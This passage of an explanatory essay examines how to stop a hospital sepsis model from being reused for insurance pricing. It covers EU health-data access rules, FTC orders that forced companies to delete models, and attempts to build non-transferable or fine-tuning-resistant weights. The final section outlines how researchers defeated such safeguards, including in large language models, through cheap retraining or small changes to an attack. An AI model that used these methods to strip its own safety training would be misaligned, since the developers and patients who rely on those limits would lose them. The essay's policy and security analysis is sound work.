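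When the company asks to take the model out, Article 73(2) requires the access body to review the request. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. Article 73(2) does not mention trained models, so the access body would presumably have to decide whether the weights are anonymous, using tests like those in the EDPB's opinion. A model that passed these tests could still be as useful to an insurer as to a hospital.

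A company that uses the data for a prohibited purpose, takes personal data out of the enclave or tries to identify patients can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also revoke the company's permit and exclude it from the system for up to five years.

### What binds the model after the download

If the sepsis company itself started pricing insurance with the model, a regulator could argue that this violated Article 54. The Regulation defines electronic health data to include non-personal data, so the article's ban on discriminatory insurance terms might cover the downloaded weights even though the GDPR did not. The company could reply that the weights are a product of the research and no longer health data, and no court will have to decide the question for some years.

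The argument is weaker against an insurer that buys the model. Article 54 is addressed to health data users, meaning those granted access by an access body or another authorised body. The insurer never applied for access, so it has no permit to lose. The ban on harmful decisions also refers to decisions about people based on their own health data, and the insurer's customers may not have been in the dataset. The GDPR and the AI Act would still apply to the insurer's use of the model on those customers. The AI Act treats pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk but does not ban it.

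An access body could close much of this gap by adding special conditions to the permit. It could forbid the company to sell or publish the weights, or require the company to keep them on a server and log every query. It could then punish a sale as a breach of the permit, but only if it discovered the sale.

Auditing the model also becomes harder after the permit expires, because the data in the enclave has to be deleted within six months. Deletion protects patients but removes the evidence needed to test the model again. The user can ask the access body to keep the formula for recreating the dataset, but that works only if the hospitals still hold the same records. If a stronger attack appeared a few years later, there might be no way to check which patients it exposed. The company should therefore have to store a hash of the dataset and a training record before the deletion, since neither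 needs to contain readable patient charts.

### Everalbum and the order to delete a model

The United States has no general law on purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act when a company deceives people about how it uses their data or treats them unfairly. Since 2019, some of its orders have required companies to delete both the data and the algorithms they built with it. The FTC issued such an order that year against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data under false pretences.

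The first well-known case about AI models involved Everalbum, a Californian company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. In 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by person. It told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to train its own face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. NBC News reported this in May 2019.

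The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final that May. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without consent, and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. It had 90 days to delete the models and then had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a new model that used no data from Ever's users.

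The order's wording avoids the problem with anonymous models in Europe. It covers every model trained on the data, regardless of what an attacker could extract from the weights, so Everalbum would have had to delete even a perfectly private face recognition model. The words "in part" also cover a model that Everalbum had trained mostly on public photos.

### Later deletion orders

The FTC used the same remedy in several later cases, including these:

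| Company | What people were told | What the company did | How it came to light | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its Kurbo app helped children and families to eat well | Collected data from children under 13 without parents' consent | Not publicly explained; the complaint cites the sign-up process and birth dates in users' profiles | The children's data and models trained on it |
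| Ring, 2023 | Its cameras kept homes secure | Let staff view private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Press reports in 2018 and 2019 | Models and other products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers were not told about face recognition | Used it to flag suspected shoplifters, with many false matches | A Reuters investigation in 2020 | The images and any algorithms developed with them |
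| Avast, 2024 | Its software protected people from online tracking | Sold their browsing histories through a subsidiary, Jumpshot | Press reports in January 2020 | The data given to Jumpshot and any algorithms derived from it |

In January 2025 the FTC finalised a similar order against Gravy Analytics, a company that sold people's location data. The FTC alleged that Gravy kept using the data after learning that people had not given informed consent. Gravy had to delete its past location data and the products it had developed from that data, with some exceptions.

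Some of these cases are only partly about data collected for one purpose and used for another. WW mainly broke a rule on parental consent, and the FTC's main objection to Rite Aid was that its system wrongly accused shoppers. Ring and Avast are closer to the sepsis example, because people gave them data for protection and the companies used it for something else.

Confirmation of the deletion came mainly from the companies. FTC orders of this kind require sworn reports and let the agency demand documents and interview employees. Ring also had to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme regularly. A company that lies risks prosecution and penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But a sworn statement can't prove that no engineer kept a copy of the model, just as a deletion certificate can't prove that no copy of an ordinary file remains.

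A company told to delete a face recognition model could use it to label new photos and train a replacement on those labels, or fine-tune the old weights and call the result new. The words "in whole or in part" might well cover both, but an inspector who saw only the new weights would struggle to detect either. If the company could use a training record to prove that the replacement started from random weights and used a declared set of photos, the FTC would have to trust it only about where the photos and their labels came from.

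Deletion is also harder to enforce once the model has spread. An order binds the company it names, and usually its successors, but not a customer who already has a copy. The FTC's Rite Aid order partly addressed this by requiring the company to tell others who had received the images or algorithms to delete them too. A similar order for the sepsis model could make the company delete its own weights and tell the insurer to delete its copy, but it would be much less effective if thousands of strangers had downloaded the weights.

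In three of the four cases in the table, as with Everalbum, journalists exposed the practice before the FTC acted. None of the cases began with a technical test of a model, so the remedy depends on employees speaking up and reporters investigating. The FTC also has a weaker case when a company states a vague purpose from the start. If Everalbum had clearly told users that it might use their photos to develop any of its products, the FTC would have found it much harder to accuse the company of deception.

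### Training a model to fail at other tasks

A developer could instead try to build the limit into the weights. Lixu Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning in 2022 to protect companies whose models are stolen or used without permission. The method trains a model to do well on approved data and badly on other data. In simplified form, the program minimises

L_allowed − min(c, a × L_blocked)

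where L_allowed is the model's error on approved data, L_blocked is its error on blocked data, a sets how much the blocked data matters, and c is a cap. Say a is 0.1, c is 1 and the error on approved data is 0.3. If the error on blocked data is 2, the total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If that error rises to 5, the total falls to −0.2, so the program prefers the model that fails more badly. Once the error reaches 10, the cap stops any further reward. Without it, the program could keep making the model worse on blocked data at the expense of the approved task. The full method also pushes the model to represent the two kinds of data differently inside.

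The original experiments used images. A model might learn to recognise handwritten digits in one style and fail on digits photographed from house numbers. The developer can also make the model work only on images that carry a hidden mark, as a kind of password.

The hospital could require the sepsis model to predict well on data from ward monitors and badly on family doctors' records. That would inconvenience an insurer, because most of its applicants are not in hospital. But the method distinguishes between kinds of data, not between purposes. An insurer that had an applicant's old ward chart could enter it and get the same prediction a nurse would. It could also copy a hidden mark from anyone authorised to use the model.

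Retraining is the more serious threat. In 2024 Ziming Hong and colleagues attacked models protected in this way, using about a tenth of the approved data and no blocked data. They altered the approved images to resemble other kinds of images and trained the model to treat them like the originals. This improved performance on the blocked data by up to about 72 percent. In 2025 Hong and others published a benchmark showing that existing protection methods generally did not withstand such attacks. A tenth of the sepsis data would be 4,000 charts, which a large health insurer might be able to assemble.

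Researchers have tried to make the block survive retraining. During training, the program repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a forbidden task, then adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning works badly. In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues tried this on a language model that read short biographies. The model could still learn to identify people's professions but was much harder to adapt to identify their gender. This comes closer to limiting a model's purpose, because the allowed and forbidden tasks used the same texts.

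In 2024 Jiangyi Deng and colleagues reported a stronger result for image models with a method called SOPHON. Adapting a protected model to a forbidden task took at least as much effort as training a new one from scratch. If that is true in general, a thief would gain nothing from using the weights for that task. Deng's team tested three ways of fine-tuning and a range of settings, but a defence trained against known attacks may fail against others.

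Similar defences for large language models have often failed in this way. Also in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences whose developers had reported them as resistant to fine-tuning. Small changes to the attack often defeated them. One defence failed when the program shuffled the order of the training examples. Leaving data out of training, instead of training the model to resist fine-tuning, has a similar weakness, as the cheap retraining of the filtered protein models showed in October 2026.

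A lock on the sepsis weights would have to survive every retraining method invented later, because the hospital could not update a copy it no longer controlled. The lock might still deter a small company without patient charts or machine learning staff. An insurer with claims records and a few engineers would probably get past it, and the hospital could not detect this if the insurer kept the altered weights on its own servers.
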